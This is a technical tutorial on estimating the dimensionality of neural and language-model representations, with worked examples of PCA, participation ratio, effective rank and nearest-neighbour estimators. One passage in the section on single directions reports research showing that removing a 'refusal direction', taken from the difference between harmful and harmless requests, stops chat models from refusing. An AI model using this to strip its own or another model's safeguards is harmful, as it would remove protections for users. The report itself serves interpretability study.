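# Estimating the dimensionality of neural representations and concept subspaces

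## What does it mean to count the dimensions of a representation?

The dimensionality of a neural representation is the number of independent quantities that vary within it. At each layer, a neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into a long list of numbers called a representation, or activation vector. Its entries often rise and fall together, so a list of several thousand numbers may contain far fewer independent quantities. Neuroscientists also study the dimensionality of brain recordings, and machine-learning researchers have borrowed some of their vocabulary.

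"Dimensionality" can mean at least three different things, and the same data can have a different dimensionality under each meaning. Much of the confusion in the literature comes from this ambiguity.

### From inputs to a cloud of points

The length of the list is the width of the network, written d. Current language models are mostly transformers, which split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one vector of d numbers for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this vector as a residual stream. Each layer adds its output to the vector, so at any depth the vector equals the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. They give its width as hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent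 Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers.

Suppose a researcher runs N texts through such a model and records the layer 16 vector for the last token of each text, the only position with access to the whole input. Each vector is a point in a space with 4,096 axes, so the N texts give a cloud of N points. Layer 17 gives another cloud. A single point has no extent in any direction, so dimension is a property of the cloud and depends on the inputs. A thousand film reviews and a thousand lines of computer code may give different counts at the same layer of the same model.

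*A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2014) gives a simple example of a cloud of points that does not fill its space. Three cameras film a ball on a spring, and each records the ball's position as two numbers per frame. This gives six numbers per frame, but the ball only moves back and forth along one line. Counting the entries that vary would give up to six, although one number is enough to describe the ball's position. Individual entries are an even worse guide in a residual stream because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space, and rotate the weight matrices to match, without changing the model's behaviour. A useful count must stay the same after such a rotation.

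### Covariance and the spectrum

Principal component analysis (PCA) gives such a count. Take a toy network of width 3 and four inputs, with representations (2, 2, 0), (−2, −2, 0), (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0). Each coordinate has mean zero; with real data, we subtract the mean first. The variance of a coordinate is then the mean of its squared values, which is 2.5 for the first two coordinates and 0 for the third. The covariance of two coordinates is the mean of their product, which is 1.5 for the first two. It is positive because the two points whose entries are largest in magnitude have the same sign in both coordinates.

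The covariance matrix C collects these numbers, with variances on the diagonal and covariances elsewhere. It is given by C = (1/N) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ, where xᵢ is the i-th representation as a column. The variance along a unit vector v is vᵀCv. *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) pictures C as an ellipsoid whose longest axis is the first principal direction, the one along which the points spread most. Each later principal direction has the greatest spread among directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones. These directions are the eigenvectors of C, and the variances along them are its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, ..., which together form the spectrum.

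In the toy example, the first principal direction is the diagonal (1, 1, 0)/√2, with variance 4. The second is (1, −1, 0)/√2, with variance 1, and the third is the remaining axis, with variance 0. The spectrum is therefore 4, 1, 0. Its sum is still 5 because the rotation only redistributes the variance. The four points vary along only two directions, so they lie in a plane within the three-dimensional space.

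In real data, the variance along a direction is seldom exactly zero. Suppose a little noise changes the third coordinates of the four points to 0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.1. The spectrum becomes 4, 1, 0.01, and counting every nonzero value now gives three dimensions. The usual remedy is to count only the directions needed to reach a set share of the total variance, commonly 80 per cent (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021, *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*). But a little noise can change this count too. Here it lowers the first direction's share from exactly 80 per cent to 79.8 per cent, which raises the count from one to two. The participation ratio and the effective rank avoid the cut-off by turning the whole spectrum into one number.

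The sample size also limits how many dimensions we can measure. N points span at most N − 1 dimensions after we subtract their mean, so 500 texts can show at most 499 dimensions, even in a model of width 4,096.

### Straight directions and curved coordinates

The spectrum shows the cloud's linear dimension, which is the number of straight directions needed to contain it. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the surface where the cloud lies. Jazayeri and Ostojic built their neuroscience review around this distinction because studies were using one word for different quantities. They call the linear dimension the "embedding dimension" and the full number of axes the "ambient dimension". Machine-learning engineers often use "embedding dimension" for the full number of axes, so "linear dimension" is the safer term.

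A circle's linear and intrinsic dimensions differ. Its points have the form (cos θ, sin θ), and no straight line contains them all, so the linear dimension is 2. If the points are spread evenly, both covariance eigenvalues are ½, so neither direction can be dropped. But the angle θ alone is enough to locate any point, so the intrinsic dimension is 1.

The ring can be bent through more directions by giving each point the coordinates (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, ..., cos mθ, sin mθ). Each coordinate has variance ½ and no two of them covary, so the spectrum consists of 2m equal values and the linear dimension is 2m. With m = 2,048, PCA would find equal variance in every direction of a 4,096-dimensional space, although one angle still fixes each point. Trained or biological networks need not be this extreme, but their linear dimension can also exceed the number of underlying variables. *Latent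 computing by biological neural networks* (2025) proves that, even in simple recurrent networks, the linear dimension can grow without bound as neurons are added while the number of underlying variables stays fixed.

A surface can have fewer intrinsic dimensions than the flat space that contains it, but not more. *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction* (2020) uses the example of a curved potato crisp, which has two intrinsic dimensions and three linear ones. It concludes that a low count from PCA is evidence that few variables are at work, but a high count is not evidence against this.

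Jazayeri and Ostojic describe a real example from recordings of mouse head-direction cells, neurons whose activity tracks which way the animal is facing. The population activity lay on a ring, with position on the ring matching the direction of the head. The ring was twisted, so its linear dimension was much larger than one. From cases like this, they hypothesize that intrinsic dimension reflects what information a population encodes, and linear dimension reflects how the circuit processes it. They add that most methods seem to overestimate both quantities on noisy data.

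A language model provides a cleaner example, because the experimenter knows the variable exactly. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. To do this, the model has to track how many characters the current line contains. For each count from 1 to 150, the researchers averaged the residual stream after layer 2, then ran PCA on the 150 averages. Six directions captured 95 per cent of the variance, and within them the averages formed a twisting curve, ordered by count. The intrinsic dimension is 1 and the linear dimension is about 6. The figure of 6 depends on the 95 per cent cut-off and on the averaging, which removed the variation among tokens with the same count.

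Gurnee and colleagues also offer a reason for the bending. On a straight line, 150 distinguishable positions would need either very long vectors at the far end or very small gaps between neighbours. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions to represent one number. A curve rippling through a handful of dimensions keeps neighbours apart without very long vectors.

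The idea of intrinsic dimension rests on the manifold hypothesis, which holds that representations lie on or near one or more smooth, low-dimensional surfaces (manifolds) inside the high-dimensional space. *Statistical physics, Bayesian inference and neural information processing* (2023) reports that recordings of neural activity have consistently supported this hypothesis. For a finite, noisy set of points, though, it holds only at certain scales. A slightly noisy ring looks like a curve from a distance, but up close the noise spreads the points in every direction. Nearest-neighbour estimators, which infer intrinsic dimension from distances between nearby points, therefore require a choice of scale.

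### Directions, subspaces and probes

The third question is how many directions encode a single concept. A direction is a unit vector u, and the position of a representation x along it is the dot product u·x, a weighted sum of the entries of x. A subspace is the set of all linear combinations of several directions. Two independent directions span a plane, and k independent directions span a k-dimensional subspace.

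To find the direction of a concept, researchers usually train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the input from the representation. A linear probe trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones fits a flat boundary between the two groups of representations. The vector perpendicular to that boundary can serve as the direction of the concept (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*).

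This practice rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode concepts as directions. Early support came from word vectors, in which the difference between "king" and "queen" roughly matched the difference between "man" and "woman". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong form, in which all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak form, in which some are. They regard the strong form as refuted by counterexamples such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. They find the weak form almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that it doesn't cover the concept in question. They propose making each claim about one model, one layer, one feature and one set of inputs.

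A dimension count can depend heavily on the choice of feature. Lee and colleagues describe a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the same pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99 per cent. A dimension count based on the black and white labels would have made the encoding look complicated and non-linear, when it was almost linear.

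The linear dimension of a cloud also doesn't give the number of concepts in it. Ferrando and colleagues describe superposition, in which a network encodes more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Toy models do this when each feature is rarely active. With superposition, a 4,096-dimensional space could hold many more than 4,096 concept directions.

### What a single direction misses

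The number of dimensions a concept occupies matters in practice to anyone who reads or edits a model's internal state. If the seven days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle, with Monday at (1, 0), then Tuesday and Sunday are at (0.62, 0.78) and (0.62, −0.78). A probe along the horizontal axis gives both the same score. It also gives Wednesday the same score as Saturday, and Thursday the same score as Friday, so it separates the seven days into only four groups.

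Erasing the horizontal direction, by replacing x with x − (u·x)u, does not remove the concept either, because the seven vertical coordinates are all different and a second classifier could still recover every day from them. Editing only the horizontal coordinate also cannot change Monday into Thursday, which is at (−0.90, 0.43). Matching Thursday's horizontal coordinate moves the point to (−0.90, 0), inside the circle and exactly halfway between Thursday and Friday.

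A high probe score does not rule out this mistake. Gurnee and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the character count and obtained an R² of 0.985, meaning that one direction accounted for 98.5 per cent of the variance in the count, but the averages lay on a curve through six dimensions. A weighted sum of the coordinates can closely track position along a curve, but moving a representation in the probe's direction will generally take it off the curve.

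Probes are also correlational, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats as a defining limit of the method. A representation may contain information that no later layer uses, so showing that the information is used requires an intervention. Gurnee and colleagues deleted the leading directions of the character-count subspace and found that the model's predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break. They also changed where the model broke the line by replacing the average for one count with the average for another within the six dimensions alone. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* reports that, in a small transformer trained on a similar task, deleting the count's subspace had no effect early in training but did increasing damage as the curve formed.

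A single direction can control some behaviours. Ferrando and colleagues cite work on refusal in chat models, where researchers found a direction by taking the difference between the average representations of harmful and harmless requests. Removing that direction from the output of every component made the models stop refusing. This result leaves open whether other directions also carry information about harm. Researchers also disagree about whether more than one direction carries information about truth.

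An edit that removes too few directions leaves some of the concept behind, but removing too many damages any other concepts that share the subspace. Because of superposition, a subspace that carries one concept may also carry parts of others, and Gurnee and colleagues warn against assuming that it belongs to one concept alone.

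## How do participation ratio and effective rank count dimensions?

Every measure in this section computes one number from the spectrum λ₁, λ₂, ..., which lists the variances along the principal directions. If D directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the exact rank, stable rank, participation ratio and effective rank all equal D. They differ when the spectrum is uneven, because each formula weights low-variance directions differently. Real spectra are so uneven that the choice of formula can change the answer by a factor of ten or more.

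### The formulas and a worked example

The exact rank is the number of eigenvalues above zero, and slight noise can inflate it. The usual alternative is to count the principal directions needed to reach a set share of the variance. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 language models for metaphors on twelve topics and turned the 9,000 answers into vectors with a separate embedding model. Reaching 90 per cent of the variance took 60 to 110 directions, depending on the topic.

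The stable rank is the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue, Σλ/λ₁. The participation ratio is (Σλ)²/Σλ². For the effective rank, we divide each eigenvalue by the total to get its share, pᵢ = λᵢ/Σλ, and then take the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the shares, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Roy and Vetterli introduced the effective rank in 2007, using the singular values σᵢ of the data matrix rather than the eigenvalues λᵢ of its covariance. If the rows of the matrix are the centred representations of N inputs, then σᵢ = √(Nλᵢ). Taking square roots reduces the ratio between large and small values, so the effective rank computed from singular values is never lower than the one computed from eigenvalues, and it can be much higher.

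These measures give different counts for the eigenvalue spectrum 4, 2, 1, 1, which has a total of 8 and shares of ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛. The stable rank is 8/4 = 2, and the participation ratio is 64/(16 + 4 + 1 + 1) ≈ 2.9. The entropy of the shares is 1.75 bits, so the effective rank computed from eigenvalues is 2^1.75 ≈ 3.4. The same formula gives 3.8 when applied to the singular values, which are proportional to 2, 1.41, 1 and 1. The exact rank is 4. Reaching 90 per cent of the variance also takes 4 directions, because the first three explain only 87.5 per cent.

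The table adds two more spectra. One has a single eigenvalue of 100 and a hundred eigenvalues of 1. The other falls as 1/i across a layer of width 4,096. The second is closer to real data because the spectra of many networks roughly follow a power law, often with an exponent near 1 (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026, *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*).

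| Measure | 4, 2, 1, 1 | One 100 and a hundred 1s | 1/i, width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | 4 | 101 | 4,096 |
| Directions for 90% of variance | 4 | 81 | about 1,680 |
| Effective rank, singular values | 3.8 | 89 | about 3,140 |
| Effective rank, eigenvalues | 3.4 | 20 | about 430 |
| Participation ratio | 2.9 | 4.0 | 48 |
| Stable rank | 2 | 2 | 8.9 |

In the last column, one layer has about 9, 48, 430 or 3,140 dimensions, depending on the formula. None of these is the true number, because a smoothly falling spectrum has no point where directions stop mattering.

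### Why the measures keep the same order

The stable rank, the participation ratio and the effective rank on eigenvalues are all exponentials of the Rényi entropy, H_α = ln(Σ pᵢ^α)/(1 − α), for different orders α. Each exponential is a count of directions. At α = 0, every nonzero share adds 1 to the sum, so the exponential is the exact rank. As α approaches 1, H_α approaches the Shannon entropy, whose exponential is the effective rank. At α = 2, the exponential is 1/Σpᵢ², the participation ratio. As α goes to infinity, only the largest share, p₁, matters, and the exponential approaches 1/p₁, the stable rank.

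Rényi entropy never increases as α increases, so for any spectrum the stable rank is at most the participation ratio, which is at most the effective rank on eigenvalues, which is at most the exact rank. All four are equal only when the nonzero eigenvalues are equal. *BenchScope* (2026), which estimates how many independent abilities a set of AI benchmarks tests, favors the participation ratio over the effective rank because it gives the lower count, and overestimating is the worse error in that setting.

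The participation ratio, which is the order-2 case, is also one divided by the probability that two units of variance, picked independently at random, belong to the same direction. Each pick belongs to direction i with probability pᵢ, so the probability of a match is Σpᵢ². The participation ratio also equals r/(1 + s²/μ²), where r is the exact rank and μ and s² are the mean and variance of the nonzero eigenvalues. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) describes this formula as the rank with a penalty for unevenness. For 4, 2, 1, 1, the mean is 2 and the variance is 1.5, so the participation ratio is 4/1.375 = 2.9, as before.

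Researchers use the names inconsistently. *Differential Functionalism* calls the participation ratio "effective rank". *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) computes the effective rank from eigenvalues, while *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) computes it from singular values, though both cite Roy and Vetterli. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-I* (2026) gives the stable rank as Σλ²/λ₁², which is the usual formula applied to the covariance matrix instead of the data matrix. For eigenvalues 4, 2, 1, 1, this gives 1.4 instead of 2. *Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality* (2026) compares several variants on a pair of singular values and notes that they agree when the directions are equally strong. Values from two papers are comparable only if both used the same formula.

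### What one very large direction does

The spectrum with one eigenvalue of 100 shows how the measures change when a few coordinates are much larger than the rest, as happens in some language models. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, cite earlier arguments that such "rogue dimensions" dominate measures of how evenly representations spread across directions.

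If a hundred uncorrelated coordinates each have variance 1, every measure in the table gives 100 except the 90 per cent count, which gives 90. Adding one more coordinate with variance 100 lowers the participation ratio to 4.0 and the effective rank on eigenvalues to 20, although the original hundred coordinates have not changed. The effective rank on singular values falls only to 89. If the new coordinate's variance is 10,000 instead, the participation ratio is 1.02 and the effective rank on eigenvalues is 1.1, while the effective rank on singular values is still 20.

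A layer can therefore have a participation ratio near 1 and still have a hundred active directions besides the largest. One way to check for them is to remove the largest component and recompute the ratio. *Representations Have Trajectories* similarly reports both the stable rank and the effective rank, because the stable rank mostly tracks the leading direction while the effective rank mostly tracks the number of weaker ones.

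A single input can also give one direction a very large variance. If a coordinate is 1,000 for one token out of 10,000 and zero for all the others, its variance is about 100. Adding it to the hundred ordinary coordinates reduces the participation ratio from 100 to 4.0.

### Centring and normalising

Centring means subtracting the average representation before computing the spectrum. Suppose the extra coordinate equals 10 for every input. Its variance is zero, so with centring the participation ratio is 100. Without centring, the offset adds an eigenvalue of 10² = 100, and the participation ratio is 4.0. The uncentred figure mostly reflects how far the representations lie from the origin rather than how many directions they vary in.

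The measured dimensionality also generally depends on how the data are centred. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) calls the result "task dimensionality" when each neuron's average across inputs is subtracted, and "neuron dimensionality" when each input's average across neurons is subtracted. This section uses task dimensionality.

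"Normalising" can refer to several operations with different effects. Multiplying every representation by the same number changes none of the measures, because they depend only on the ratios between eigenvalues. They therefore don't measure how far apart the points are, and a high dimension count is not evidence of diverse answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that metaphors about time were among the most alike of the twelve topics, with 80.5 per cent comparing time to a river. Yet this topic had one of the two highest values on both the effective rank and the participation ratio, because the small remaining variation was spread across many directions.

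Scaling each representation to length 1 removes the effect of the single extreme token above, because its entry of 1,000 shrinks to about 1. Scaling does not help much when the same coordinate is large for most inputs, since that coordinate still makes up most of each scaled vector.

Standardising divides each coordinate by its own standard deviation, so the participation ratio afterwards depends on the choice of axes. In the example with one coordinate of variance 100, standardising gives 101 equal eigenvalues and a participation ratio of 101. If we first rotate the space so that the large direction is spread evenly over all 101 coordinates, each coordinate has a variance of about 2. Standardising then divides them all by the same number, and the participation ratio stays at 4.0.

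### Why small samples give low values

The participation ratio of a sample is too low on average, and the error can be large. Chun and colleagues show that, approximately,

1/estimate ≈ 1/inputs + 1/neurons + 1/true value.

Here the true value is the participation ratio with unlimited inputs and neurons. The rule assumes centred data, representations of roughly equal length, neurons of roughly equal overall strength, and large values for all three quantities on the right. The second term matters for brain recordings, which cover only some of the neurons in a region. In an artificial network we can observe every neuron in the layer, so we can drop that term. If the true value is 200, the estimate is then about 67 with 100 inputs, 167 with 1,000, and 196 with 10,000.

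The bias comes from comparing each input with itself. For centred representations xᵢ, the sum Σλ is the average squared length, and Σλ² is the average of (xᵢ·xⱼ)² over all pairs of inputs, including those where i = j. Suppose every representation has squared length L and the true participation ratio is γ. Then (xᵢ·xⱼ)² averages L²/γ over pairs of different inputs and equals L² when an input is paired with itself. With N inputs, a fraction 1/N of the pairs have i = j, so the overall average is close to L²(1/N + 1/γ). Dividing L² by this average gives the rule above without the neuron term.

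Small samples also shrink the estimated differences between layers. Suppose one layer has a true value of 50 and another has 200, and the researcher runs 48 sentences through the model. The rule gives estimates of about 24 and 39, so a fourfold difference looks like a difference of about 60 per cent.

### The correction of Chun and colleagues

Chun and colleagues remove the bias by leaving out the self-pairs. They write the numerator and denominator of the participation ratio as averages of products of activations, then average only over combinations in which no input or neuron repeats. Subtracting the mean brings more inputs into each product, so the full formula needs at least four different inputs. To avoid looping over every combination, they sum over all indices and subtract the terms in which indices coincide. With two indices, this is the full sum minus the diagonal. For large samples,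 the corrected estimate takes about as much computation as the uncorrected one.

The corrected numerator and denominator are both unbiased, but their ratio still has a small bias because the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages. A researcher can also correct for inputs alone or for neurons alone. The method relies on random, independent sampling, so 10,000 tokens from a few long documents may contain much less information than 10,000 unrelated ones. The method does not apply directly to the effective rank because entropy, unlike Σλ and Σλ², is not an average of products of activations.

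Measurement noise needs a separate correction because it adds variance in many directions. Chun and colleagues use two recordings of the same neurons' responses to the same inputs. Wherever the original formula multiplies two values from one trial, they multiply a value from the first trial by the matching value from the second. The signal repeats across trials, so it remains in the product, while noise that averages zero and is independent between trials contributes zero on average. Two trials are enough for this correction, whereas averaging repeated trials before computing the participation ratio removes the bias only slowly as trials are added. The correction is mainly useful for brain recordings, since a language model run without randomness returns the same representation each time it receives the same input.

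The synthetic test used noisy data with a true value of 50. With 200 inputs and 100 neurons, the rule above predicts an uncorrected estimate of about 29, even without noise. The corrected estimate stayed close to 50 across a wide range of sample sizes, with a slight bias when there were very few inputs or neurons.

No one knows the true dimensionality of a brain region's responses, so Chun and colleagues tested whether estimates from recordings stayed stable as they sampled fewer inputs and neurons. They used four sets of responses to natural images: calcium imaging from mouse visual cortex, electrode recordings from two visual areas in macaques, and functional MRI from humans. The corrected estimate barely changed, while the uncorrected one depended on how many inputs and neurons were sampled. A stable estimate can still be wrong, but the synthetic test had already compared the method with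 a known answer.

The language model test used a Llama 3 base model's 4,096-number representation of the last token for 483 sentences in each of nine languages. Correcting for the limited number of sentences made the estimate nearly independent of that number. Correcting for the limited number of neurons made almost no difference, as expected when the whole layer is visible. With a tenth of the sentences, about 48 per language, the uncorrected estimate was much too low at every layer. It still rose and then fell across layers, but lost some of the finer detail.

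A local version of the method gives zero weight to points outside a small ball around a chosen point, then averages the estimates over all choices of that point. This estimates intrinsic dimension rather than linear dimension. On noisy synthetic data, the corrected local estimate approached the true value as the balls shrank, while TwoNN, a popular nearest-neighbour method, gave a much higher value than the true one. TwoNN also gave the higher value on recordings from macaque visual cortex, but the true dimension of those data is unknown.

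### RankMe and the link to performance

*RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) helped make the effective rank popular in machine learning. It studied image networks trained without labels to produce similar outputs for two altered versions of the same picture. This training can lead to dimensional collapse, in which the outputs vary along only a few directions. Garrido and colleagues proposed using the effective rank, computed from singular values, to judge a training run without labels, and called this measure RankMe.

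They argue, partly from linear algebra, that collapsed inputs limit what any linear classifier can do, because the rank of a linear probe's outputs can be at most 1 higher than the rank of its inputs. They tested the idea on 110 networks from five training methods, using 11 image datasets. Within a method, networks with a higher effective rank usually had more accurate probes. Choosing training settings by effective rank instead of labelled ImageNet results lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point on average.

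Garrido and colleagues wrote that a high rank is necessary but not sufficient for good performance. On a dataset of car models, the best network trained with one method did not have the highest rank. They also warned against using rank to compare networks trained with different methods.

They found that 10,000 images were enough for the effective rank to reach more than 95 per cent of its final value for outputs of width 2,048, and they used 25,600 in their experiments. The effective rank fell by around half when they switched from the training dataset to other datasets, but the number of singular values above a tiny threshold hardly changed. This suggests that the same directions were still present but some had become weaker.

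A result from Garrido and colleagues illustrates the difference between linear and intrinsic dimension. During training, a second small network called a projector transforms the 2,048-number representation, and RankMe measures the effective rank of the projector's output. In one experiment, the output had 8,192 numbers and an effective rank above 2,048. Its intrinsic dimension cannot exceed 2,048, because 2,048 numbers determine the output completely. The projector had bent the surface into additional linear directions, so the team capped the value at 2,048.

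Later tests weakened the case for effective rank as a measure of quality. *LiDAR* (2023) reported that a different label-free measure predicted better than RankMe. Arputharaj and colleagues compared several such measures on 260 vision models and six datasets. Intrinsic dimension was the most reliable predictor of accuracy, but every measure's reliability depended on the architecture and the training objective. Because published models rarely include the projector, they computed RankMe on the representation itself, so they did not exactly repeat the original test. They suggest that effective rank can detect collapse but misses much of what makes a representation useful, since it also counts directions that don't help separate the classes.

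Kulkarni and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. They trained 108 small models, with 4 million to 75 million parameters outside the embeddings, and varied settings such as batch size and weight decay. They mainly measured the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, the weights that turn the final representation into scores for each possible next token. Models with a higher effective rank tended to perform better, but there were many exceptions. Training settings also strongly affected the effective rank, and larger batches raised it without reliably improving the model. The effective rank of the last-layer representations varied little between training settings and did not explain the differences in performance.

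The measures do seem to detect badly failed training. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained the same small transformer eight times, changing only the initial weights and the order of the data. The five successful runs had early-layer participation ratios between 98 and 107. The three failed runs, which were clearly worse at predicting text, had ratios between 30 and 46. Among the successful runs, those with higher ratios tended to score slightly higher on LAMBADA, a word-prediction benchmark, but Oskin attributes the differences in score to noise.

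### Networks rewritten to compute the same function

Some methods for choosing the number of components depend on the choice of axes, even though the spectrum itself does not. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, applied five rotations to the residual stream of each of five small language models and adjusted the weights so that the outputs stayed the same. Any count that describes the model itself should therefore have stayed the same too.

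Karasan tested parallel analysis, a standard method for estimating how many components stand out from chance. The method shuffles the values of each coordinate separately across the token representations for a passage, which keeps each coordinate's variance but destroys the correlations between coordinates. After many such shuffles, it keeps components in order of decreasing eigenvalue, stopping at the first whose eigenvalue does not exceed nearly all of the corresponding shuffled ones.

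Parallel analysis can give different results for the same spectrum because each coordinate's variance depends on the axes. In the earlier spectrum with one eigenvalue of 100, if the large direction lies along a single coordinate, shuffling leaves that coordinate's variance at 100, so the largest shuffled eigenvalue is at least 100 and parallel analysis keeps no components. If the direction is spread evenly over all 101 coordinates, each has a variance of about 2. With enough inputs, the shuffled eigenvalues are then also small, and the method keeps the large component.

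In Karasan's cleanest test, which centred the data but did not standardise it, rotation changed the number of components for 1,141 of 1,200 passages, even though the covariance spectrum stayed the same apart from rounding error. The full procedure, which also standardised the coordinates, gave a different count for 79 per cent of passages in the median comparison. Most of these changes were small, with a typical shift of 2 components and a maximum of 12, compared with an original median count of 39. The count remained a fairly reliable rough guide to size, but its exact value depended on the axes.

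The procedure used the chosen components to decide whether a passage contained the evidence needed to answer a question, so even small shifts could change its decisions. Rotating the model reversed a median of 26 per cent of them, while repeating the random shuffling without rotation reversed none of 1,200. Two alternative scores that do not depend on the axes distinguished the passages about as well and stayed the same after rotation. One of them keeps enough components to account for 90 per cent of the variance. All five models were small and all the tasks involved question answering, but the dependence on axes follows from the method itself. Karasan also proves that no shuffling scheme based only on the data can keep every coordinate's set of values, treat all rotations alike and still remove the correlations.

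The participation ratio, the effective rank, the stable rank and the 90 per cent count depend only on the spectrum, so they all pass this test as long as the researcher does not standardise the coordinates first. All four still depend on how the directions are scaled relative to each other, so stretching one direction changes them even though it does not change the exact rank. The same problem affects attempts to count the dimensions of a single concept.

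## How do nearest-neighbour methods estimate intrinsic dimension?

Measures based on the spectrum give a dimension of 2 for points spread evenly around a circle, although the intrinsic dimension is 1. Nearest-neighbour methods can recover the correct value because they use only the distances between nearby points, and a short stretch of a smooth curve is almost straight.

These methods estimate dimension from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If points lie at random along a line, doubling the radius around one of them roughly doubles the number of neighbours inside. On a flat sheet the number quadruples, and in a solid block it grows eightfold. In general, the number of points within distance r grows as r^D, where D is the intrinsic dimension. If a point has 10 neighbours within distance 1 and 80 within distance 2, then D is about 3, since the number grew by a factor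 of 8, or 2³.

A fixed radius that suits a dense part of the point cloud may include no neighbours in a sparse part. The most widely used methods therefore fix the number of neighbours and measure the distances to them.

### TwoNN and the ratio of two distances

Facco and colleagues introduced TwoNN ("two nearest neighbours") in 2017. For each point, it computes the ratio μ = r₂/r₁, where r₁ and r₂ are the distances to the nearest and second-nearest neighbours, so μ is at least 1.

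To see how μ depends on D, draw a ball around a point that just reaches its second neighbour. The nearest neighbour is somewhere inside this ball and, if the density is constant there, it is equally likely to be anywhere in it. For μ to exceed some number x, the nearest neighbour has to lie within r₂/x of the centre. That smaller ball has (1/x)^D of the volume of the larger one, so

P(μ > x) = x^(−D).

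The second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for a quarter of the points when D = 2, but for only about one point in a million when D = 20. Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface, so the neighbours of a point are all at almost the same distance from it.

Setting x = e^t gives P(ln μ > t) = e^(−Dt), an exponential distribution with mean 1/D. The estimate of D is therefore one divided by the mean of ln μ, or

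D ≈ N / Σ ln μᵢ.

A mean log ratio of 0.5 gives a dimension of 2, and a mean of 0.05 gives 20. High estimates are sensitive to small changes in the mean, so a drop from 0.05 to 0.04 raises the estimate from 20 to 25. Facco and colleagues instead estimated the dimension by fitting a straight line to the distribution of the ratios after discarding the largest ones, which tend to be noisy.

The density no longer appears in the formula. If one region is ten times as crowded as another, r₁ and r₂ are both smaller there, but their ratio has the same distribution. The density only has to be roughly constant within each small neighbourhood. Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues (2026), in *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality*, prove a strong version of this for a related estimator that averages −ln ln μ. For independent random points on a smooth surface, the estimate converges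 to the true dimension for any density that has an upper limit and never falls to zero.

With 10,000 independent ratios, chance alone would put the TwoNN estimate off by only about 1 per cent, so larger errors come from data that break the method's assumptions.

### Using more neighbours

Levina and Bickel's maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE), from 2004, uses the distances to the k nearest neighbours of each point. By the same argument as before, if we fix the distance rₖ to the k-th neighbour, the other k − 1 are spread at random inside a ball of that radius. Each ln(rₖ/rⱼ) then has mean 1/D, so the estimate at one point is

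D ≈ (k − 1) / Σ ln(rₖ/rⱼ), with the sum running over j = 1, ..., k − 1.

Suppose a point's four nearest neighbours (k = 4) are at distances 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2. The natural logs of 2/1, 2/1.2 and 2/1.5 are 0.69, 0.51 and 0.29, which add up to 1.49. Dividing k − 1 = 3 by this sum gives an estimated dimension of 2.0. This estimate is too high on average when k is small. Replacing k − 1 with k − 2 corrects the bias in large samples, and here it lowers the estimate to 1.3. The variance of the corrected estimate at a single point is about D²/(k − 3), where D is the true dimension. With k = 20 and D = 10, the typical error is still about 2.4, so a usable estimate has to combine many points.

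We can combine the estimates from individual points by taking their arithmetic mean, or by averaging the log ratios first and then inverting, which amounts to taking the harmonic mean. If two points give estimates of 2 and 20, the arithmetic mean is 11 and the harmonic mean is 3.6. MacKay and Ghahramani showed that the harmonic mean is the maximum-likelihood estimate if all the points share one dimension and their estimates are independent. Points whose neighbours happen to be almost equally far away give very large estimates, which inflate the arithmetic mean. Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025) confirm in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* that the harmonic mean works much better at small k.

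GRIDE, which Denti and colleagues published in 2022, uses two distances, as TwoNN does, but lets the researcher choose how far out to look. It compares the distances from each point to its n-th and 2n-th neighbours. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, write k for the farther of the two, so k = 128 compares the 64th neighbour with the 128th, and k = 2 gives the same ratio as TwoNN. A ball reaching the farther neighbour contains twice as many points as one reaching the nearer, so it should have about twice the volume. If μ is the ratio of the two distances, then μ^D ≈ 2, or D ≈ 0.69/ln μ. For example, if the 128th neighbour is typically 1.035 times as far away as the 64th, D is about 20. GRIDE itself uses the full probability distribution of the ratio to find the D that makes the observed ratios most likely.

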